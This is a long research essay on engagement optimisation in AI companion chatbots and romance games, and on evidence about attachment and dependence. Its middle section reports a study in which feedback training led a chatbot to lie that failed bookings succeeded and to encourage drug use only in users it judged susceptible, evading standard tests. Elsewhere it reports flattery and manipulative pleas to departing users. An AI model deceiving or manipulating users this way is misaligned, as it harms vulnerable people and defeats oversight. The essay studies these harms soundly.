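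The studio behind a live game can see spending change within a day. When the update without Valko came out, daily spending on *Love and Deepspace* peaked at $906,000, compared with $6.7 million on the day of the previous major update. A studio can also show different offers to different groups of players. Its writers still have to produce every scene, whereas a chatbot company can collect evidence about millions of different replies and use it to choose the next one.

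XiaoIce, the chatbot Microsoft released in China in 2014, was an early example of optimising for engagement. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes its main target as "conversation-turns per session", the average number of exchanges in one conversation. XiaoIce averaged 23. At each turn, the software chose a skill, such as casual chat or recommending a song, and then a reply. The developers used conversation length as the reward and looked for choices that increased it.

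XiaoIce's developers also used data to choose her character. They analysed conversations between millions of people and labelled users as "desired" or not, depending on whether their chats contained things like swearing and bullying. Most of the desired users were young women, so the developers made XiaoIce an affectionate, funny 18-year-old girl on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. A bishōjo game designer would have relied on experience and taste to make the same decision.

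Zhou and colleagues knew that their target could reward bad behaviour. A chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeatedly asking what the user means, but people soon tire of this and stop coming back. The team therefore averaged the number of turns over one to six months. They argued that useful skills would also do well on this measure, because a chatbot that quickly books a concert ticket shortens that conversation but earns the user's trust.

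Optimising for a long-term average discourages tricks that annoy users, but it can still reward a habit that they enjoy and would be better off without. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that the longest session in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, about one every 15 seconds. The paper treats such sessions as a sign of XiaoIce's value to users. They could also mean that the user was unable to stop, and they raise the average in both cases.

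### How Chai chose its replies

The developers of Chai, a companion app with user-made characters, published a more direct method. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how they trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking.

1. They collected 50 million excerpts from conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each one, they knew how many more messages the user had sent and whether the user had asked for a different reply.
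2. They labelled a reply as engaging if the user continued the conversation. In one version, the user had to send at least two more messages.
3. They trained a small language model, called a reward model, to predict this label from the reply and the conversation before it.
4. When a user wrote to a character, the chatbot generated four possible replies. The reward model scored them, and the software sent the one with the highest score.
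5. They ran the old and new systems at the same time on randomly chosen groups of users, which developers call an A/B test, and compared the results.

The rule for choosing a reply in step 4 is:

reply sent = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N}

Here r₁ to r_N are the candidate replies and R(r) is the predicted chance that the user will continue after reply r. "Argmax" means the candidate with the highest predicted chance.

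Suppose the user tells Mika, the invented bakery owner, "Long day. I should probably go to bed." The chatbot generates three candidate replies, and the reward model gives them these invented scores.

| Candidate reply | R(r) |
|---|---|
| "Good. You look terrible. Sleep." | 0.38 |
| "Was it Phil again?" | 0.71 |
| "Fine. Then you won't hear what the landlord said about you." | 0.86 |

The software sends the third reply. All three suit Mika's persona, and nobody wrote an instruction to keep the user awake. But the software makes a similar choice at every turn, so after a few hundred messages Mika seems to the user like someone who always has more to tell. The reward model can't account for the user's sleep, because its training data recorded only what happened in the chat.

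#### What the live tests found

The developers followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. They compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

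The model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on how many users returned. Asking for a different reply usually means the user disliked the first one, so a model that gets fewer such requests may be choosing better replies. A rise in engagement can therefore come partly from better replies. The margins of error for day 30 were about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the last two models may be due to chance.

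The percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have stayed for a month, an increase of 30% means that 13 did. The paper is unfinished in places, with an "X" where some numbers should be, though the main results come from large tests on real users. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for new replies, ratings and return visits, but not whether people slept less, felt lonelier or tried to cut down.

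Users' own ratings were a weaker guide, as reward models that predicted how many stars a user would give a reply lengthened conversations by less than 10%. A company that follows this evidence will pay more attention to what people do than to what they say they like, although someone who struggles to stop chatting may continue without wanting to.

Training the reward model on ten times as many examples improved it more than twice as much as making the model ten times larger. This gives companies that already have many users an advantage. The chatbot in these tests was far weaker than those of 2026, but the selection method works with any model that can produce several different replies.

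### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Chai used its reward model to choose among replies, without changing the chatbot. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what can happen when developers train the chatbot itself on users' approval. The researchers began with a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to make approved replies more likely, and repeated the process over several rounds.

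In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to give such replies within a few rounds.

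Because real people would often prefer honest advice, the researchers changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving the others sound advice.

If 98 of a chatbot's 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other 2 only of encouragement, giving everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals and encouraging everyone gets 2. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets all 100 approvals by responding to each accordingly, so training favours it.

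The chatbot identified susceptible users from descriptions of their character, some of which suggested they were gullible or too dependent on it. It still identified these users when the descriptions did not call them gullible. The notes that companion apps store about users might contain similar clues.

Two safeguards only partly worked. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. When another model removed harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather.

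Standard tests for flattery and abusive language found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users for manipulation. An outsider who tests a companion app with an ordinary account could miss this kind of manipulation too, however many messages they send.

The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not that a company's chatbot has learned it from real users. The simulated users were designed to be easy to exploit, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Real users' ratings are noisier, and people may change their minds about a reply after seeing its consequences.

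In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people excessively. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The flattery was widespread enough for users to notice within days, but manipulation aimed at only a few people would be harder to notice.

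### Which companies are known to do this

Chai and the developers of XiaoIce described optimising for engagement in their own papers. This is strong evidence of what Chai did in 2023 and XiaoIce's developers did in 2018, but not of how their current systems work. OpenAI acknowledged training on ratings, which reflect approval more than time spent. The reports on Meta's Project Omni describe when its chatbots send messages, but do not show that Meta used return visits to train their replies.

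Other companies are only suspected of tuning their characters' replies for engagement. Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that Character.AI had not disclosed whether it optimised for user feedback. Characters' pleas to departing users might be a sign of such training, but their personas can also explain it. Rauh and colleagues' audit shows that all five apps use their interfaces to encourage payment and return visits, so it is plausible that some also tune their replies for the same purpose.

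A character's behaviour doesn't reliably show what its company optimises for. In the study of goodbyes, Chai used manipulative tactics less often than any other app except Flourish, even though it has the best-documented history of optimising for engagement. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, or its reward model may have favoured other ways of keeping people interested. To find out whether a company optimises its replies for engagement, an investigator would need to see what its reward models predict and which results it uses to decide its A/B tests.

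## Evidence on attachment and dependence

Researchers have to question users, read their conversations or run experiments to learn how a character affects people's lives, because usage logs alone can't show this. They have done much more of this research on chatbots than on romance games, although the games are decades older.

Many researchers use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction to tell dependence from enthusiasm. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), alters their mood, and has to increase to have the same effect (tolerance). It also conflicts with the rest of their life, they feel bad without it (withdrawal), and they return to it after trying to cut down (relapse). The World Health Organization's narrower definition of gaming disorder requires loss of control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other activities, and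 continuing to play despite harm, typically over 12 months.

Researchers have no agreed definition of chatbot addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, cite critics who doubt the concept because there is too little evidence that chatbot use damages people's lives. Conflict and relapse are better signs of dependence than withdrawal, which is especially hard to interpret because anyone attached to a companion will miss it.

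### Players and fans

The clearest accounts of love for scripted characters come from online forums. For *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, Karhulahti and Välisalo read 71 discussions (1,667 messages) from 2009 to 2018. The people in love knew that the characters were fictional, as Saitō and Galbraith would expect, but for some this knowledge was the painful part. One person had loved a cartoon character for years, could not concentrate at school and said the obsession was straining a real relationship. Another loved Monika, the heroine who deletes the other girls in *Doki Doki Literature Club!*. This fan knew she was "all fake and scripted" and found her picture comforting in bad moments, but still begged for a miracle to make her real.

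The first post describes conflict with school and a partner, which suggests dependence, while the second mainly describes attachment. Neither character could hold a conversation. Many of these discussions began with someone asking whether such feelings were normal or healthy, so they probably over-represent worried people. Karhulahti and Välisalo do not propose that such love is a disorder.

Surveys of players have mostly measured things other than dependence. Gong and Huang's *Finding love in online games* examined how Chinese women's social anxiety and social lives related to their bonds with characters in mobile otome games, and to their plans to keep playing and spending. PsyPost's headline for its report on the study, *Social anxiety makes young women more prone to establishing in-game romantic relationships*, makes a causal claim that a survey can't establish. Anxious women may turn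 to the games, or women who spend their evenings on the games may become more anxious about meeting people. Wanting to continue also isn't the same as dependence, since most people want to keep playing a game they enjoy. Song and Fox's *Playing for Love in a Romantic Video Game* (2016) examined how Chinese women's bonds with characters related to their beliefs about romance, not whether they could stop playing.

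For *What factors attract people to play romantic video games?* (2020), Koike, Loughnan and colleagues surveyed 43 people in Japan and then another 281. People were more interested in playing if they wanted to improve their social skills or relieve negative feelings, and they considered a humanlike voice and touch important. Relieving a bad mood is one of Griffiths's six components of addiction, but people also commonly watch comedies for that reason, so this motive alone doesn't show dependence.

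Some of the evidence comes from related genres. *From virtual attachments to real-world fertility desires* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 612 players of *Chinese Parents*, a game about raising a child. Players who were more absorbed in the game felt more friendship towards its prewritten characters, and these emotional bonds were linked to their wish to have children. The researchers treat such bonds mainly as healthy and did not look for dependence.

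Research on problem gaming rarely separates romance games from other kinds. *Relational Victimization and Video Game Addiction among Female College Students during COVID-19* describes one view that players' bonds with characters may satisfy a need to belong that real life leaves unmet, and another that in extreme cases these bonds may replace real relationships and hold back a student's development. *Hikikomori in the Middle East* (the Japanese word means prolonged social withdrawal) reports a dispute about whether withdrawal leads to problem gaming or the reverse. It also notes a lack of research on whether offline games do less harm than online ones. That gap matters here because a classic visual novel is offline and has an ending, while a gacha romance is online and keeps adding events.

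None of these studies followed players of romance games over time and tested them for gaming disorder. Four decades of bishōjo games therefore provide good evidence that scripted characters can inspire attachment, but hardly any evidence of how often players become dependent.

### ChatGPT users over a month

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT in 2025. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone "honey". No human read the conversations. The researchers focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, including about 6,000 of the heaviest users.

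Even among these heavy users, most showed any given sign rarely or never. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide these people, who matter most for this question. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Over time, emotional signs among heavy users mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether ChatGPT had caused the increase or something had happened in those people's lives.

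The second study was a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 finished.

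The best-known results concern time. The table shows how each outcome changed with longer daily use, after adjustment for people's earlier scores.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

These coefficients are small, and the trial's random assignment of voices doesn't help explain them, because participants chose how long to talk. Their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. A bad month might make someone both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could have caused these changes.

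Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more informative. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than those who typed. But the engaging voice also led people to use ChatGPT for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and the equal-time comparison leaves out any harm caused by that extra use. The voice's advantages also faded among heavier users. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of topic did.

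ChatGPT also did not play a girlfriend in the trial. About 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and average dependence after the first week was 1.45 on the five-point scale. The trial is therefore better evidence of how a few minutes of daily conversation affects the general public than of how life with a companion like Ani affects its users.

### A warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, which found little effect of memory, also tested how much a chatbot should behave like a friend. The researchers first found a direction in the model's internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They then shifted those calculations along it while the model was writing:

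h′ = h + λv

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the conversation at one stage of the model's processing, v is the direction, and λ sets the strength. At λ = +1, the model joked, confided and claimed to have lived experiences. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five strengths and assigned them either emotional topics or British politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones over the month.

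| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance |

Because the warm chatbot was assigned at random, loneliness or a romantic temperament can't explain these differences. The differences are the best evidence so far that a company can increase attachment by changing a character's manner.

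In the first session, people found the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points, as they had tired a little of the warm version and grown to like the cold one. Yet their sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, slightly faster with the warm chatbot. Most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" an activity from "wanting" it, and in severe addiction people continue to want something they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues see an early, mild version of that pattern in these results.

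They also sorted participants by whether their own liking and sadness had gone up or down. In 23% of people, sadness had risen while liking fell. The researchers calculated how many people would have to use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for one more person to show this pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share with the warm chatbot − share with the cold one)

The difference was about 4 percentage points, or one additional person in every 23. For people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, it was about 9 points, or one in every 11. The pattern is a weak sign of dependence. Sorting people by the direction of two trends puts everyone in one of four groups, so small random changes will put some people in the worrying one. The pattern also doesn't show that people neglected anything or tried and failed to stop. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more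 convincing than the 23% figure.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the chatbot's affection was set to about λ = 0.5, and the strongest setting put people off. A typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3. A persona that is "adoring" from the first message may therefore create less attachment than a moderately friendly one, at least among ordinary adults who were not looking for an AI girlfriend.

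When the study ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. The participants may have grown fond of the chatbot, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and some people may just have been polite. Averaged over all strengths, people with warm chatbots were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

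### People who chose a companion

Surveys reach regular users of companion chatbots, whom these trials mostly miss. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more, mainly Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. People with longer sessions were a little lonelier, but the correlation was only 0.10, so session length accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness. The link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for personality, social network size and other factors.

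Session length correlated more closely with problematic use, at 0.30. A statistical method then sorted the respondents into seven groups, two of which scored high on problematic use. "Fulfilled Dependent Users", 18% of the sample, had long sessions but were less lonely than average and said the chatbot had improved their dealings with people. "Lonely Moderate Users", 14%, were lonely, had few social contacts and preferred the chatbot to humans. A high score for problematic use therefore doesn't by itself show that someone's life is going badly. The groupings are rough at best, because they overlapped so much that on a standard test the average person fitted another group slightly better than their own.

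Character.AI users show a similar split. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults on the platform, 237 of whom donated their chats. People who used it more intensively reported higher well-being overall, but those who said they mainly used it for companionship reported lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, 95% CI −0.70 to −0.25). This negative link was stronger for people who used the chatbot intensively or told it more about themselves. People with small social networks were slightly more likely to want companionship from the chatbot, but there was no sign that it made up for having few friends.

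These results depend on who counts as a companion user. Only 12% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Among the donors, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were romantic role-play, and the users may have been writing a story without wanting a lasting relationship. A survey that asks only about main purpose would therefore miss many attached users, and a search for romantic language would include people who are playing a game.

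### Accounts of compulsive use

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation, 32% conflict with other activities, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. One person said they had repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app, felt chest pain when doing anything else, and could relieve the stress only by chatting.

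The researchers divided the cases into three types:

- *Escapist Roleplay* (125 cases) means getting lost in stories and fictional worlds. Some people had several chats open with different versions of the same character, much as a player reads several routes, but a visual novel eventually runs out of routes.
- *Pseudosocial Companion* (86 cases) means treating the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. One user fell for a character called "Clingy GF", who made them feel that for once the focus was on them.
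- *Epistemic Rabbit Hole* (13 cases) means being unable to stop asking questions and following up the answers.

According to Shen and colleagues, all three types depend on the "AI Genie", their term for users' ability to get almost exactly what they want with very little effort. Preoccupation was more common in the role-play cases, while trouble managing emotions came up more often in the companion cases. If this difference is real, the bond with a character is only one way to become dependent, and the more common type resembles compulsive reading or daydreaming. In 22 entries, people described an existing habit of daydreaming that interfered with daily life. Users also blamed customisation, simultaneous chats and constant agreement. When someone tried to delete their Character.AI account in 2025, a message warned that they would lose "the love that we shared".

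The teenagers' posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* are more mixed. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi took 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Some teenagers found comfort, explored who they were or practised difficult conversations. Others described lost sleep, falling grades or withdrawal from friends, and knowing that the character was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. The researchers used a language model to classify which posts came from people aged 13 to 17. They checked 1,000 of its decisions and found that about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenagers' were correct, but that it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts.

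Both teams found their material by searching for words about addiction, distress or difficulty stopping, so Shen and colleagues' figures do not mean that 32% of chatbot users neglect other activities.

Donated conversations are less one-sided, because nobody selected them for distress. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversation histories from 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, looking separately for signs of emotional overreliance and for harm connected to the relationship with the chatbot. It found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of the histories and evidence of harm in 10.5% (12 histories).

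The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes users telling the chatbot about their private lives, which accounted for over a third of all the signs. Another quarter came from users treating it as a companion with experiences of its own, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". Five people said they didn't need to talk to others, and there was one case of compulsive return. Five histories contained 61% of the messages with any sign, so intense reliance was again concentrated in a few users. The harms were mostly anger, sadness or distress during the chat, though six histories showed dependency.

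Dated histories covered a median of only a few hours, which is too short to show a habit developing. Nguyen and colleagues also left out 41 histories that consisted only of role-play, because a character's feelings may not be the user's. This was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded the kind of use that most resembles a bishōjo game and was most common in Shen and colleagues' posts.

### Evidence of benefit

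Many people use AI companions because they feel better after talking to them, and experiments have found this benefit, at least in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three colleagues found that a conversation with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, people who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after their sessions. Feeling heard explained much of the improvement.

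Kirk and colleagues found a similar lift in mood, 2.5 points out of 100 larger with the warm chatbot than with the cold one. The lift shrank over the month, and the warm group was no less lonely than the cold group at the end. A companion can apparently ease loneliness for an evening without reducing it in the long run, though that relief still has some value to someone who is alone. Because both groups had a chatbot, the comparison doesn't show whether having one is better than having none.

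The topic of conversation mattered more than the warmth. People who discussed their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, whereas those who discussed politics were better off. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have spent more usefully.

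Chatbots designed to help with a particular problem have done better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of a wellbeing app at several institutions. Students had to use the app twice a week but averaged about 3.5 days. Their positive feelings held up better than those of students without the app, but depression, anxiety and anger did not change. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a single conversation with a chatbot that questioned people's beliefs about a past relationship reduced their distress. The researchers checked again a week later. The control group only filled in questionnaires, so talking to a sympathetic friend or writing for an hour might have helped as much.

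Users did not need to love either chatbot to benefit from it. The breakup chatbot's task was complete after one session, whereas a companion that helps in the same way has no natural stopping point. But people with nobody to talk to may not want a course of treatment, and regular company may itself be the benefit for them.

### Who becomes a user, and who answers surveys

Lonely people may be more likely to choose AI companions, which would make users lonelier than other people even if the product had no effect. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 300 are lonely. A fifth of the lonely adults get a companion, but only a twentieth of the others do. There are then 60 lonely users and 35 who are not lonely, so 63% of users are lonely, compared with 30% of the town. If the companion then cures the loneliness of 15 users, 47% of users are still lonely. A survey taken at that point would make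 the companion look harmful because users would still be lonelier than other adults, even though it had helped some of them.

Real data seem to reflect a good deal of selection, with people who already have lower well-being more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. Among Character.AI users who had chosen companionship, well-being was clearly lower. When Kirk and colleagues assigned warm chatbots at random, well-being didn't change. Selection would explain both results, but so would a harm that appears only after more than a month or with more than ten minutes of use a day. Loneliness and use may also increase each other. For example, someone might start chatting because their friends have moved away, then turn down an invitation because the chat is easier, and so have more reason to chat.

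Selection also affects who takes part in studies. Manoli and colleagues recruited some of their heavy users from Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups for fans of each chatbot, where contented users are easier to find than on addiction forums. Surveys of current users leave out everyone who quit, whether from boredom or because the chatbot was ruining their sleep. The conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied came from the 167 of 303 survey respondents who agreed to share their chats, and people with something embarrassing to hide may well have refused.

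The trials avoid some of these problems, but their participants were mostly ordinary adults paid to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. A rare harm that affects isolated people after six months would hardly show up in such a sample.

New media have also often caused alarm that later faded. Critics once worried that novels, comics and television would ruin young people, and Tamagotchis got children into trouble at school. People also readily call their own habits addictions. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans described themselves as addicted to their phones. Some of what chatbot users report also appears in the forum posts that Karhulahti and Välisalo collected, most of them written years before ChatGPT existed.

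This history is a good reason to distrust headlines, but it doesn't settle the question. Gaming caused alarm for decades and most players were fine, but the World Health Organization still recognised a disorder in some of them. If novelty explained the bond with chatbots, people should become less attached as they get used to them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, enjoyment faded as expected, but sadness at parting grew. Researchers would need to observe users for a year or more to see whether that continues.

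### The missing comparison

No study covered here randomly assigned people to either a scripted character or a conversational version of the same character. The closest comparisons involve people who had already chosen which kind to use. In the study of imagined losses that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite game character, but not to be noticeably more disappointed. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a study of romance between humans and AI, also included players of romance games and asked about their favourite characters, their attachment and any changes in their mental state. Interviews like these can describe how the two experiences differ, but they can't show whether conversation caused the difference, because people who want a character to answer them will choose a chatbot.

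Researchers have made more progress in testing one feature at a time. They have varied a chatbot's warmth, memory, topics, readiness to agree and replies to a goodbye, but not the features that come most directly from games, which are affection scores, daily rewards, appointments and a jealous persona. None of the experiments followed people long enough to see whether they struggled to cut down their use.

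A better experiment could randomly assign people to different versions of one app featuring Mika, the invented bakery owner. For six months, everyone would see the same drawings, hear the same voice and follow the same main story, while other features would vary between versions.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user picks from written replies | The user types anything, and a model answers as Mika |
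| Affection score | None | A visible score unlocks scenes |
| Memory | Each visit starts afresh | Mika mentions earlier visits |
| Schedule | Mika never writes first | Mika makes appointments and sends messages |

Four features with two versions each make 16 combinations. Another group would have no app, so the researchers could see how the season or a school holiday affects loneliness.

The number of participants depends on the size of effect the researchers want to detect. A common rule of thumb is:

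people in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Detecting a small difference (d = 0.1) would require about 1,600 people with each version of a feature, or 3,200 in all. The same 3,200 people can be used to test all four features, because half of them have a score, half have memory, and so on.

The most important question needs more people. It is whether a game device becomes riskier when the character can converse, which the researchers would calculate like this:

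extra effect = (effect of the score with free conversation) − (effect of the score with written replies)

Detecting an extra effect of 0.1 takes about four times as many participants, or 12,800. A university would struggle to recruit so many, but Chai has run tests on that scale.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) counts a relationship as an attachment or social bond only if it lasts, the person seeks contact, separation causes distress, and the relationship matters to them. A study should therefore run for months, log visits and at some point interrupt contact. In this experiment, the researchers could take Mika's app offline for a week, then ask whether people had missed Mika herself or just a way to pass the time. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) similarly distinguishes the fear of losing a companion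 from annoyance when a tool stops working.

All of this would measure attachment, but to measure dependence the researchers would also need to record participants' sleep, work or school, and time with friends, and ask them to halve their use for two weeks. A follow-up several months after the story ends would show whether the people with written replies had moved on sooner than those who could still talk to the character.

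Ethics would limit what such an experiment could include. The researchers would have to screen out people at risk, explain the features beforehand and stop if participants came to harm. Knowing about the features might weaken their effect. No ethics board would allow a version of Mika who threatens to kill herself when a user leaves, as one character did to a woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews. Evidence about the worst behaviour will probably have to keep coming from people who have already experienced it.

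## Design limits and legal rules

Companies and lawmakers have had to set limits without such an experiment. The evidence for these limits is uneven, and nearly all take something away from users who like their companion as it is.

### Goodbyes and needy characters

The best-supported limit is a ban on asking users to stay when they leave. De Freitas's experiments showed that such appeals keep people in a chat after they have said goodbye, and Flourish works without them. The limit can be a single line in a persona. Mika, the invented bakery owner, might have the instruction "Teases the user about leaving, but never asks them to stay or hints at what they will miss." She can then answer a goodnight with "Lock the door behind you." The instruction covers hints because those like "one more thing" kept people longest and annoyed them least. Users lose little from the ban, though some like being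 asked to stay.

Neediness and jealousy are harder to limit because they can be the whole point of a character. A ban on jealousy would rule out the yandere, a character whose love becomes obsessive, whom many people enjoy. A narrower rule would let a character be jealous of fictional rivals but not of the user's real friends. The model would then sometimes have to ask whether someone the user mentions is real, which would spoil the scene. Some users would also miss feeling needed. The case for limiting either trait depends mostly on users' accounts, since nobody has tested a needy or jealous persona over several weeks.

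*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a precedent from dating apps. Match Group used "someone likes you" messages to bring people back or sell them subscriptions. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and makes it easier to cancel. The order still allows Match to sell romance to lonely adults. Like those messages, an AI companion's claim that she was lonely all weekend is untrue, but many users know this and enjoy it as fiction, so the comparison is imperfect.

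### Scores, breaks and endings

An affection score doesn't have to reward time spent. Ani's leaked rules let a user reach the intimate range in as few as seven messages. With a cap of 10 points a day, the same progress would take a week, whether the user chatted for ten minutes a day or four hours. But a daily cap encourages daily visits, because users can't make up the points from a missed day. A weekly cap would let them choose their days, and the score should not fall while they are away. Either cap would irritate users who like to play through a story in one weekend. No experiment has isolated the effect of scores, so capping them is a reasonable guess.

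Evidence from games gives little support for time limits. In 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023, *Nature Human Behaviour*) analysed more than seven billion hours of play before and after the change and found no credible sign that heavy play became less common. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so the study could have missed a fall in heavy play among children. A break reminder is an even weaker measure, and it may interrupt someone who is upset and has nobody else to talk to. For adults, a limit that users set for themselves makes more sense, because it helps people who are trying to cut down without restricting anyone else.

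Designers could give companions a planned ending, which visual novels have and most companions lack. Mika's story might run for twelve chapters and close with her selling the bakery, after which the user could still read the old conversations. Visual novels suggest that endings limit use better than they limit attachment. Endings can also hurt, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became sadder when they were about to lose their chatbot. For someone who wants a companion to say good night to for years, an ending defeats the purpose. For adults, a planned ending therefore seems defensible only if they choose it at the start.

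### Memory, notice and measures of wellbeing

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that users be able to control what a companion remembers, export their history and get both technical and emotional help with leaving. It cites research in which users struggled both to keep conversations they valued and to remove private details. A page of stored notes would let Mika's user correct "The user is allergic to walnuts" to "Nora is allergic to walnuts". Deleting a note has to remove the information from the running summary and the old chats too, or Mika may mention the allergy again. Seeing the notes can spoil the illusion, so users should be able to leave the page closed. An exported history may contain friends' secrets or a persona that another user wrote.

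These controls protect privacy and make it easier to leave. They probably won't make people much less attached, because in two large experiments memory had little effect on how close people felt to a chatbot.

Advance notice of a change gives users time to save their chats and say goodbye. Protests over GPT-4o show that many want this, though Ai Rui's user knew the date and still wasn't prepared. Notice can also conflict with safety. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, and a required month's notice would have kept the update running. A notice rule would therefore need an exception for urgent faults.

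Finally, a company can measure wellbeing alongside use. Suppose a new version of Mika lengthens conversations by 10%, but the share of users who say they tried and failed to cut down rises from 4% to 5%. A company that looks only at conversation length will release the new version. If each group had 10,000 respondents, about the number in Chai's tests, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference this large. However, the company would have to ask users about sleep or loneliness and store the answers, and people who are struggling may not reply.

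### What adults may choose

The main objection to all these limits is that adults should be free to choose their own company. They are free to read tragic novels, play games all weekend and stay in unwise relationships, and an AI companion may be the best part of a lonely person's day. Limits can also do harm, as in 2023, when a restriction imposed by Replika's company made its companions turn cold and distressed users.

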